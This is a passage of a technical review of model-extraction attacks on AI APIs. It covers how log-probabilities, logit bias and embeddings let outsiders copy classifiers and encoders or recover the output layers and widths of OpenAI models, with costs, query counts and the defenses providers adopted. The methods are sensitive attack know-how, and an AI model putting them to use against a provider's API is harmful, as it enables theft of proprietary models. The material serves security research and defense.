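The error is again the total variation distance between the student's and teacher's distributions, here averaged over inputs and weighted by how often each occurs. If the teacher answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and the student with probability 0.6, the error on that input is 0.1.

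The table shows how fast the best possible student's error falls, given the least favorable teacher and mix of inputs. The last column applies each rate to 100 inputs, 1,000 labels and a target error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What the student sees | Worst-case error | Answers needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | √(SA/n) | 1,000,000,000 |
| Sampled-label probabilities | SA/n | 10,000,000 |
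| Full distributions | S/n | 10,000 |

For hard labels, SA is 100,000, and √(100,000/n) equals 0.01 when n is 100,000 divided by 0.0001, or one billion.

### Where the three rates come from

A student with hard labels has to estimate probabilities by counting. If a label has a probability of 0.5, an estimate from 100 answers to the same input is typically off by about 0.05, and one from 10,000 answers by about 0.005. The rate contains a square root because making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many answers. The student also has to estimate these probabilities for A labels on each of S inputs.

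If the API shows the probability of each sampled label, the student doesn't have to estimate it by counting. A single appearance of a label gives its exact probability, so the remaining error comes from labels that have not yet appeared. After m answers to one input, most of these labels have probabilities of about 1/m or less, so their total probability is at most about A/m. If the n answers are spread evenly over the S inputs, each input gets n/S of them, and the error is about SA/n.

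With full distributions, a single answer is enough to learn everything about an input. The only remaining error comes from inputs that have not come up, and the same reasoning gives an error of S/n. This assumes that inputs arrive at random, some of them rarely. An API customer who could list all 100 inputs would need only 100 requests. Choosing the inputs would help much less with the other two kinds of access, where labels still have to appear before the student can learn them.

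Seeing the sampled label's probability reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of 1/error, so it helps most when someone wants a precise copy. Seeing the full distribution reduces the number by a further factor of A, whatever the precision. With a target error of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the three figures in the example become 10 million, 1 million and 1,000.

The student also has to be trained to use the probabilities correctly. Zhao and Zhu show that one natural way to add sampled-label probabilities to standard training counts them twice, so the student learns the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. A teacher that splits its answers 80 to 20 would produce a student that splits them about 94 to 6, and more data would not correct this. A different training objective removes the bias and achieves the rate in the table.

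### Teachers that nearly always give the same answer

The figure of a billion answers applies to teachers that spread their answers over many labels. Zhao and Zhu also give a finer bound for hard labels, under which the average error is at most on the order of

√(ξSA/n) + S/n

Here ξ measures how unpredictable the teacher is. It is twice the highest probability, over all inputs, that the teacher gives a label other than its most likely label for that input.

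If the teacher always gives the same label for the same input, ξ is zero and only S/n remains. A hard label then contains as much information as a full distribution, and the example needs about 10,000 answers either way. If the teacher gives its most likely label at least 95 percent of the time on every input, ξ is at most 0.1 and the bound falls from a billion answers to 100 million. At 99 percent, a student that always gives the teacher's most likely label is within the target error of 0.01, so the other probabilities help it little.

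The next token is easier to predict at some points in a text than at others. After "Los", it may be almost certain, while a story could begin with many different words. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, at about 905 million positions in reasoning text. At 97.9 percent of these positions, the 15 most likely tokens held at least 95 percent of the probability. If a teacher had only 15 labels, full distributions would reduce the number of answers in the example by a factor of 1,500 instead of 100,000.

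The concentration varies, though. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in a smaller Qwen model trained on math problems, the 20 most likely tokens left out an average of 17.6 percent of the probability. Nie and colleagues also prove that, with a large vocabulary, this hidden share is typically the greatest possible distance between two distributions that fit the same API reply. A list of 20 log-probabilities can therefore leave a good deal unknown about the distribution at a single position, though the student may not need to know it.

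### Why the ratios are not forecasts for language models

Zhao and Zhu treat the inputs as unrelated entries in a table, so the student can't use what it learns about one input to learn about any other, even if the two differ only by a comma. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts. Taken literally, the theory implies that even a student with full distributions would need more than 10⁴⁵ answers in the worst case.

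Real student models generalize from far fewer answers. Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used only hard labels in *MeaeQ* to copy four text classifiers built on BERT, an early Google language model. After 320 to 960 answers, depending on the task, the copies agreed with the originals on 80 to 87 percent of test inputs on average. Almost none of that agreement can have come from seeing the same inputs before.

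The theory about low logit rank replaces the table with a structure that links different prompts, but Zhao and Zhu's analysis has no such structure. They acknowledge that very large sets of inputs and labels require models that generalize, and that their upper bounds don't account for what a student learned before it was trained on the teacher's outputs.

Links between inputs could also make probabilities more useful than the table suggests. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that a teacher's full distributions on some inputs can carry information about its answers to other inputs that the student never saw. This information disappears as the softmax temperature, which controls how sharp or flat a distribution is, approaches zero and the distributions turn into hard labels. The actual reduction in answers needed for a language model could therefore be smaller or larger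 than the theory's ratio, and finding out which requires experiments.

### Copying BERT classifiers from labels alone

An early test on language models found that probabilities made very little difference. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, trained BERT to do several tasks and then tried to copy the resulting models as an outside customer would, without the original training data. They queried each target with text based on Wikipedia and trained the public BERT model on the answers. For three of the tasks, they compared training on the probability of every label with training on only the top label.

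| Task | Labels | Answers | Estimated cost | Target's accuracy | Copy trained on probabilities | Copy trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a movie review positive or negative? | 2 | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 2 | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 66.0% |

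Access to the probabilities raised the copy's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, and Krishna and colleagues concluded that hiding them was not a viable defense. The number of answers mattered much more on the yes-or-no questions, where fifty times as many, at an estimated $516, raised accuracy from 66.8 to 72.7 percent. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1 percent, so the cheaper copy had not learned much. On movie reviews, the copy scored 91.4 percent with the original number of answers. A tenth as many gave 89.6 percent, and ten times as many brought no improvement.

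These results don't contradict Zhao and Zhu, because accuracy depends only on the top label. A copy that gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent scores the same as one that gives it 99 percent, but their total variation errors are very different. The tasks also had only two or three labels, so a distribution could add little, and the copies started from the same public model as their targets. Copying a language model that chooses among 150,000 tokens hundreds of times per answer is a harder test.

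### Text and logits on the same data

More recent experiments have made this comparison with models that write text. In the cleanest design, two students train on identical teacher-written answers, and only one also receives the teacher's probabilities. This design also matches the choice a provider faces, since an API that returns log-probabilities normally returns the text as well.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found no clear benefit from probabilities. The teacher model played six text-adventure games with a record of its earlier attempts in the prompt, and the student had to learn to play as well without the record. The starting model scored 18.5 on average, and the teacher scored 45.6. Students trained on the teacher's sampled tokens reached 43.1, and students trained on its full distributions at the same positions reached 43.4. When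 the share of the teacher's advantage that students kept was calculated for each game and then averaged, it was 84.2 percent with sampled tokens and 82.0 percent with full distributions. Full distributions were 8.5 points better in one game and 3.8 points worse in another.

The teacher and student in this experiment were the same model, apart from the record in the prompt. The student therefore had less to learn than a competitor's model would, which may be why the extra detail added so little.

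Probabilities mattered more in Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), *Inherited or Learned?*. The researchers trained a narrow behavior into teachers of about 3 billion parameters and used 3,000 prompts to test how well it passed to students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Some students received only the teacher's text, and others received the same text with its logits. Measured against students with no teacher, text alone transferred about three quarters as much of the behavior as text with logits in Qwen models, and about half as much in Llama models. The researchers ran the text-only comparison only in these two settings, where they had already seen that the teacher made a difference. The results concern one unusual behavior and are weak evidence about general ability, but they show that adding probabilities to the same text can transfer more of a behavior.

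Nie and colleagues distinguished more finely between kinds of access. They trained a teacher, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, on school math problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. They then measured how much of that gain different student models could recover when they started from the original model. They repeated the test with a teacher trained to write code.

| What the student learned from | Share of math gain recovered | Share of coding gain recovered |
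|---|---|---|
| 20 most likely tokens, on the problems only | 12% | 46% |
| Full logits, on the problems only | 56% | 44% |
| Teacher-written solutions | 96% | 100% |
| Teacher-written solutions and logits | 103% | Not reported |

The students trained on logits alone had only the teacher's next-token predictions at each point in the question, not its worked solutions. The increase from 56 to 96 percent therefore reflects the value of training on worked solutions, and is not evidence that text works better than probabilities on equal data. Comparing 96 with 103 percent is a fairer test of what the probabilities add. Both figures varied by about 2.5 points between training runs, and the higher-scoring student had also trained on additional Wikipedia text, so the probabilities may have contributed less than the difference suggests.

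The same experiment also casts doubt on using total variation, or any similar distance, to predict how well a skill will transfer. After training without a teacher, a student's probabilities on Wikipedia text still differed from the teacher's. Training on full logits closed 99 percent of that gap, and training on the top 20 tokens closed 98 percent. But the first recovered 56 percent of the math gain and the second only 12 percent. Most tokens in an encyclopedia article have nothing to do with solving math problems, so a student can match the teacher on nearly all of them and still lack the skill.

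### Training on ordinary text with a teacher's probabilities

A teacher's probabilities can also supplement text that the teacher did not write. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models from scratch on web text, with and without the full distributions of a 3-billion-parameter teacher. After 10 billion tokens, the students with a teacher averaged 42.1 on a set of language tests, and those without averaged 40.4. Their losses, which measure how badly they predict the next token, were 2.75 and 2.81. After 100 billion tokens, the test scores were 46.2 and 45.0, and the loss was 2.48 for both. More text made up for the missing probabilities in the loss, but a small difference in test scores remained.

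It is less clear how many probabilities a student needs. When Anshumann and colleagues kept only the teacher's 12 most likely tokens, the student's loss after 10 billion tokens of training was 2.87, worse than with no teacher. Ghita and Desai did not see this problem when they trained a smaller Qwen model on the probabilities of the 15 most likely tokens. Their model scored 47.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.4 percent for students trained on the probabilities of all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary.

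The two results are compatible because the training differed. Anshumann and colleagues' student learned to treat every omitted token as impossible. Ghita and Desai compared only the relative probabilities of the tokens they kept, and their student was a finished model that already assigned reasonable probabilities to the rest. A short list still has risks. In another model family, Nemotron, students trained with lists of 13 or 26 tokens failed to mark the end of their reasoning, so the researchers could not score them. Ghita and Desai did not train a student on text alone, and all their Qwen students trained on reasoning text scored lower on MMLU-Pro than the same model had before distillation. Their result shows that the top 15 tokens can replace a full distribution, but it does not show that a student needs probabilities at all.

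Other choices can matter as much as access to probabilities. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, trained compressed student models to sort financial headlines into 35 categories, using either the teacher's outputs or its logits. They found that how much general knowledge the students kept depended mainly on whether the training material included the teacher's reasoning. When it contained only category labels, students trained on logits lost general knowledge, while those trained on outputs kept it. But the students trained on outputs were trained with a method that freezes the original weights, which could itself explain the difference.

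None of these experiments measured how many extra text answers would make up for an API's missing log-probabilities, which is what Zhao and Zhu's ratios describe. That number may not be stable. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) varied the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 for four copying methods. With more answers, the copies' capability stayed about the same with one method, rose slightly with another and fell with the other two, in one case sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 answers.

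## What log-probabilities revealed about commercial models

The experiments in the last section used a teacher's probabilities to train a student. In March 2024, two research teams independently showed that probabilities can also reveal facts about the teacher. Carlini and colleagues, in the study of production models introduced in the first section, recovered the complete output layers of two OpenAI models for $16 in total. A team at the University of Southern California (USC) estimated the size of another OpenAI model in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Both teams used log-probabilities and logit bias, which OpenAI offered to its customers as ordinary settings at the time.

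### How answers reveal a model's width

Researchers call the length of a model's internal state its width. The toy model from the first section has a width of 2 and computes three logits. The prompt "The cat sat on the" produced the state (2, 1) and the logits 3, 2 and 0. Suppose a second prompt produces the state (1, 3) and the logits 4, 3.5 and −2.5. A third prompt whose state is the sum of those two states, (3, 4), gives the logits 7, 5.5 and −2.5, which are the sums of the corresponding logits for the first two prompts.

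Every later prompt will also give some combination of the first two lists, because only two numbers enter the output layer. Someone who saw only the logits could count how many lists they needed before every new one was a combination of those they already had. Here the count is 2, the width of the model. In mathematical terms, the logits lie in a space with no more dimensions than the internal state has numbers. Carlini and colleagues prove that the count never exceeds the width, and equals it if the prompts are varied enough and the output layer has no redundant columns. Log-probabilities work just as well as logits, since they are the logits with the same number subtracted from every entry in a list.

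Real answers contain rounding errors, so a new list is never an exact combination of old ones. The researchers instead looked for the point after which extra dimensions contributed almost nothing. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, that point was 2,047. The estimates were exact or off by one for five of the six open models they tested. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768. The estimate was 757 because the model effectively uses only that many dimensions at its usual numerical precision.

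OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only five tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 for its newer models. Customers could use logit bias to see the others, as with "moon" in the first section.

### What the two teams obtained

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, the only commercial ones for which they had permission in advance.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Output layer | Cost of the output layer |
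|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not extracted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found, not published | $200 | Not extracted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found, not published | $800 | Not extracted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers chose not to recover the last three output layers, to keep those weights secure. For ada and babbage, the typical error in a recovered weight was 0.0007 or less, after an adjustment described below. By comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 on the open models. The researchers could also tell from the data which of two common methods ada and babbage used to normalize their internal states.

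These attacks needed far more requests than you would guess from their prices. Copying Ada's layer took up to 20 million requests, and the estimates for the GPT-3.5 models reach 400 million each. At 500 requests a minute, the limit of the hypothetical service in the first section, 20 million would take four weeks and 400 million about a year and a half. The rate limit would have been a bigger obstacle than the bill for a customer with a single small account.

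In February 2024, the USC team studied a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo. For under $1,000, they collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of next-token probabilities and found a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096. They argued that widths are traditionally powers of two and that faulty answers could only have raised the measurement, so about 500 of them would explain the difference. Since most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, they thought GPT-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. Its total could be much higher if it activated only part of its network at a time.

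The measured upper limit is better supported than the guess of 4,096, which assumes that the width is a power of two. Babbage-002's width of 1,536 is not a power of two, and neither are two of the four LLaMA widths that Carlini and colleagues list, 5,120 and 6,656. OpenAI knows the actual width, but outsiders cannot check the guess because the figures are unpublished.

### What stayed hidden

The recovered output layers differ from the real ones by an unknown transformation. In the toy model, doubling the first number in every internal state and halving the first number in every row of the output layer leaves every logit unchanged. The state (2, 1) becomes (4, 1), the row for "mat" changes from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), and the logit is still 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 3. More generally, customers would see the same answers if a model's designer mixed the internal numbers in any reversible way and made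 the output layer undo the mixing.

For a model of width h, the unknown transformation contains h² numbers. That would be about 17 million for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose output layer has 131 million entries. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the output layer exactly from logits alone for the usual designs of transformer, the type of network behind most language models. To measure their errors, they first had to find the transformation that best aligned their result with OpenAI's real weights, which an attacker would not have.

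Neither team recovered any other layer or a working model. Carlini and colleagues explain in a blog post about the work that the method relies on the output layer being linear, and that a single nonlinear step, such as those between earlier layers, would stop it.

### Costs with and without log-probabilities

Carlini and colleagues also measured how many requests an attacker needs under more restrictive APIs. In the table, 0.25 requests per logit means each request reveals four logits. Each additional bit of precision halves the error.

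| What the API offers | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities and logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One log-probability and a logit bias with only two settings | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias and no log-probabilities | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing log-probabilities multiplies the number of requests the attack needs by about 15. The researchers also state that having both features makes the attack ten times cheaper, but they don't explain that figure, which is probably a round number. If costs rose in line with requests, copying ada's output layer would have cost about $60 instead of $4, which is still cheap. They calculated that their best method without log-probabilities needed at most twice the theoretical minimum number of requests, so better techniques could not reduce the number much further.

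For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, with an assumed width of 4,096, the USC team estimated a cost of $512 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. The second figure is 32 times the first, but it assumes a less efficient method than the one Carlini and colleagues found. The team also noticed that OpenAI's API sometimes returned slightly different probabilities for identical requests, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. Working around these inconsistencies, which nobody had designed as a defense, raised the $512 estimate about fivefold, to $2,724.

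Both teams needed logit bias because neither knew another way to recover full sets of probabilities. Log-probabilities only made the attack cheaper, so a provider that withdrew them but kept logit bias would have raised the cost of the attack without preventing it.

The USC team also estimated that, once someone had worked out the space in which a model's logits lie, getting each further set of probabilities would take about 800 requests instead of at least 20,000. That person could publish the result for others to use, and it would stay useful as long as the provider kept the same output layer, even if the API changed.

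### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues discovered the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. They tested it in November. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, along with several others in case a variant worked on their APIs. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. They published their paper only after both changes, and deleted the data they had collected from OpenAI's models.

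After OpenAI's change, logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities the API returned. A developer in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, had been using the bias to get log-probabilities for particular tokens and asked for another way to get them. Anthropic didn't need to make a similar change because its API had never accepted a logit bias.

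The paper had proposed a similar rule, under which customers could use log-probabilities or logit bias but not both in the same request. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the reply. Customers had been able to use that combination to get log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens as well.

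The rule keeps both features available, but an attacker can still carry out the more expensive attack with logit bias alone. The researchers acknowledged that the providers' changes made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible.

### Other defenses the researchers proposed

Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but both teams pointed out that developers use the setting to keep a model's output within a fixed format or steer its style. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting customers ban tokens but not adjust their scores, which would support some of the same uses.

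They had several other ideas:

- Rate limits: the provider could restrict how many requests with a logit bias a customer may make on the same prompt. The limit could not depend on the model's width without revealing it. The provider would also have to track every customer's requests together, because one person can open many accounts, and this creates a privacy risk.
- Noise: small random changes to the logits would prevent the attack if they were large enough, but could make the model less useful.
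- A false width: the provider could add faint random dimensions to the output layer. In one test, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. It hides the model's size and barely affects its answers.
- Detection: the provider could look for suspicious patterns of requests. Earlier detectors of this kind have often been vulnerable to attack themselves.

A model could also have an output layer without this weakness. Carlini and colleagues considered splitting the layer in two and adding a nonlinear step between the parts, but the second part would be very large. The USC team mentioned existing designs that avoid the bottleneck and noted that a provider would have to train a new model to use one.

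The two teams disagreed about how much the leak matters. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability and did not publish until providers had acted. The USC team saw no need for providers to change their APIs. They argued that knowing a model's width does not help a competitor improve its own model, whereas customers can use the same information to detect unannounced changes to the service. Their argument is persuasive for the width alone but weaker for full sets of probabilities, which they acknowledged could make other kinds of copying cheaper.

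### Getting closer to the real weights

Later work has shown that going beyond the 2024 result is expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) builds on the fact that nearly all language models rescale their internal state just before the output layer. This puts every state on the surface of a sphere, which the output layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse, so the shape can identify the model that produced a set of log-probabilities.

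The ellipse also contains information about the weights. An attacker who found it would know how the output layer stretches each direction, which would determine part of the unknown transformation. Carlini and colleagues calculate that about half of the unknown numbers would remain to be found.

Finding the output layer up to the transformation takes roughly as many full sets of probabilities as the model is wide. Finding the ellipse takes about half the square of the width. Because each set also costs more for a wider model, doubling the width multiplies the bill by about eight. Using OpenAI's prices from September 2025, Finlayson and colleagues estimated these costs:

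| Model | Width | Sets of probabilities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

For babbage-002, this is nearly 90 times the earlier estimate of $12 for the output layer. The last row assumes that the model would cost as much to query as GPT-4-turbo.

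The attacker would then have to compute the ellipse, and doubling the model's width multiplies that work by about 64. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. Extrapolating from small cases timed on 64 processors, they estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years. They warned against taking such extrapolations too seriously and could not rule out a faster method. Still, the attack becomes impractical somewhere between the smallest commercial models and the larger ones.

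### Rankings without probabilities

An API that ranks tokens from most to least likely reveals information about the model's output layer, even if it hides their probabilities. Two tokens that tend to rise and fall together in these rankings probably have similar rows in that layer. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed that, with enough rankings, they could approximate the output layer of Pythia-70M, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens and a width of 512.

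The result was much coarser than the one from log-probabilities, and the mathematical guarantee behind it relies on assumptions that real models meet only roughly. Shorter lists also made the reconstruction much worse, and below about 16,000 tokens it resembled the target less than the output layer of a separately trained sister model did. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could safely limit the list to a number of tokens equal to the model's width. On an open model with 8 billion parameters, a limit of 4,096 tokens, far above OpenAI's maximum of 20, gave enough protection by the same standard.

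The finding affects one of the 2024 proposals, which was to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. This change would block the precise attack but could still allow the approximate one, because customers who can ban tokens can work out a ranking even if the API never displays one.

### Which models still return log-probabilities

The newest models from OpenAI and Google offer less log-probability information than their predecessors. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, does not support log-probabilities or a custom temperature. Carlini and colleagues had warned that an unrestricted temperature setting might also leak logits. The changelog entries for later models, including GPT-6 Sol and the GPT-6.2 family, do not mention log-probabilities.

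OpenAI's restriction is older than GPT-6. A customer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, says the company's reasoning models had not offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. But a developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports getting some from GPT-5.1, while also quoting an error message that they are unavailable for reasoning models.

According to OpenAI's help page, logit bias is still available on "supported Chat Completions models", though the page does not list them. In October 2025, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta wrote that customers could still use the setting to work out the log-probability of any token on a handful of OpenAI models. OpenAI's 2024 change therefore did not block access to this information on every model.

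Google added log-probabilities and then withdrew them within about a year. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced in July that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers, would return log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta were therefore mistaken when they wrote three months later that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to offer them. Customers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly stopped supplying them.

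In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug and was told that the change was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer returned them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a customer in the earlier thread had reported losing them on a 2.5 model. The reply did not mention logit bias or later generations of Gemini.

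Google has also limited log-probabilities by quota. After three requests, a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* received an error message that the account had reached its daily limit for requests of this kind. Such a quota lets a developer examine a few answers but makes it much harder to collect the millions needed for an extraction.

Anthropic did not offer logit bias in March 2024. According to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, it did not offer log-probabilities in October 2025 either.

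Neither OpenAI's changelog nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for withdrawing log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues presume that providers want to prevent attacks, including those that steal weights or recover hidden prompts from a model's output. This is plausible, but preventing weight theft alone seems a weak reason. OpenAI had already made that attack more expensive in 2024 while still offering log-probabilities, and the attack never recovered more than one layer.

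## What embedding access gives away

OpenAI and Google have cut back on log-probabilities, but both also sell embeddings, which contain far more numbers. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (2026) lists OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's Gemini Embedding 001 as turning each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

Customers use vectors mainly for search. The service converts every document and every search query into a vector, and the customer's software looks for documents whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query's. A search for "How do I get my money back?" can then return a page about refunds that contains none of those words.

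### Three things called embeddings

An embedding service runs an encoder, which turns an input into a vector and does not generate text. Researchers also use "embedding" for two parts of a text-generating model.

| Name | What it is | Does the customer receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Service embedding | One vector for a whole text, from a model built for search and comparison | Yes |
| Internal state | The numbers a text-generating model computes at each token on the way to the next one | Normally not |
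| Output layer ("embedding projection layer") | A fixed matrix of weights that turns the internal state into logits | No |

Some encoders are built from text-generating models, including the family described in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026). A text-generating model normally uses only the earlier tokens as context for each token. The developers removed that restriction, so that each token's state also reflects the tokens after it, and then averaged all the states into one vector. Averaging loses information. In the toy model, the states (2, 1) and (1, 3) average to (1.5, 2), but so do countless other pairs.

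Vectors also create a privacy risk, separate from copying. Someone who obtains a customer's stored vectors may be able to recover the text they were made from. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) extends this attack to more commercial services.

### Why vectors are good training material

A classifier that sorts movie reviews into positive and negative reveals at most one bit per answer. An encoder might return a vector of 1,024 numbers for each review. Two positive reviews get the same label, but their vectors can also show that one praises the acting and the other the music.

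A student model can learn from every number in an embedding. Suppose the teacher's embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the student's is (0.8, 0.6). The student's first number is 0.2 too high and its second is 0.2 too low, so training can correct each separately. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstiess (2025) call this "dense supervision" and believe it is why their students could train well in small batches. *Can't Steal?* (2022) found that image encoders were easier to copy than image classifiers, and attributed this to the richer information in the encoders' outputs.

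None of this exposes the encoder's weights. An attacker can recover the weights of a linear model with d inputs from d + 1 queries, but an encoder passes its input through many nonlinear layers, and very different networks can produce similar vectors. Vujanic and Rückstiess trained student models with 23 million parameters to imitate teachers with 109 million and 335 million, so the students' weights could not have matched the teachers'.

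The vectors also differed. On a scale from 0 to 2, the best search-focused student's vectors were on average about 0.3 away from the teacher's, which is an angle of about 17 degrees. The student copied the teacher's behavior without reconstructing the model, and search quality suffered little because the right document only has to be closer to the query than the wrong ones are.

### Experiments on copying encoders

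The early targets were image encoders. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) spent $16 to copy one that Clarifai sold as a paid service. Using the service as intended, to train and test four image classifiers, cost them $931.60. They also copied OpenAI's CLIP encoder with 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor. OpenAI had used 400 million image-text pairs and 592 processors for 432 hours to train the original. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93 percent as accurate as those built on CLIP. But the four test tasks were simple, such as recognizing digits and traffic signs, so the figure doesn't show how much of CLIP's broader ability the copy had.

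Dziedzic, Boenisch and colleagues (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Encoders Are Easy to Steal but Hard to Defend*, copied sentence encoders using as few as one query for every 40 examples in the originals' training data. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, point out that the earlier team assumed the copier knew the original's architecture and training data, which a customer of a commercial service usually doesn't.

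Tamber and colleagues targeted two live services, from OpenAI and Cohere. They collected vectors for about 9.2 million web passages and search queries, and used 8.7 million of them to train versions of BERT. Training the larger version took 268 hours on a rented processor and cost roughly $198. Vujanic and Rückstiess distilled an openly available encoder, which is legitimate, but their method also needs only texts and the vectors returned for them.

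The table gives results on BEIR, a collection of search tests on varied subjects. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model puts relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

| Original | Training texts | API bill | Training | Original's score | Copy's score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 8.7 million | $68 | $198 | 52.8 | 47.1 | 89% |
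| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 8.7 million | $88 | $198 | 52.5 | 46.7 | 89% |
| arctic-embed-m-v1.5 (open) | About 6.5 million | None | Up to 100 hours on one processor | 56.1 | 53.9 | 96% |

The two teams used different selections of BEIR tests, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others. For both commercial models, computing made up more than two-thirds of the total cost, so a slightly higher API price would not have changed the total much.

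The averages also hide large differences between subjects. On tests that resembled its training texts, the Cohere copy scored 71.8, slightly above the original's 71.1, but on a fact-checking test it scored 70.7 against the original's 89.0. A copy trained on one kind of text works well on that kind of text and less well on others.

Far fewer texts were enough for a partial copy. With 100,000 training texts, a smaller student of Cohere's model scored 67.5 on the familiar tests. A smaller student of OpenAI's model scored 59.4, while OpenAI's model itself scored 71.7. Tamber and colleagues think Cohere's model was easier to copy because Cohere probably built it on BERT, like the students. This is a reasonable guess, but the two services also differ in other ways, including vector length. Cohere had also published vectors for the passages used in training, and limits on API requests don't restrict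 the use of published data.

Vujanic and Rückstiess's result suggests that a broader mix of texts could produce closer copies. An encoder the same size as their student, which its developers had trained with the same data and procedure as the teacher, scored 50.9, three points below the student. Adding training methods that use a teacher's internal workings as well as its vectors did not improve the results. Vujanic and Rückstiess tested only English and left open whether the method would need changes for encoders built from text-generating models. In July 2026, *Embedding Inference Attack* still cited Tamber and colleagues' experiment as the demonstration that API access alone can be enough to copy a commercial encoder.

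A provider may lose little when someone copies its model cheaply. By 2024, Merrick and colleagues had released a free encoder built on BERT that scored 55.1 on a similar set of search tests, compared with the 55.4 reported by OpenAI and the 55.0 reported by Cohere. Anyone who only wanted good search could have downloaded that encoder instead of spending nearly $300 to make a worse one.

The one advantage of a copy over an independent encoder is that its vectors are compatible with the original's. Tamber and colleagues encoded queries with their larger Cohere copy and used them to search documents encoded by Cohere's own model. This scored 51.9, against 52.8 when Cohere's model encoded both. A customer with such a copy could pay Cohere once to encode the documents and nothing for later searches. Tamber and colleagues also warn that someone could study a copy to design pages that rank artificially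 high in searches that use the original.

### Does a copied encoder put the main language model at risk?

Copying a provider's embedding model for under $300 would show that its main language model is in similar danger only if the two models are closely related and the vectors carry over the main model's abilities.

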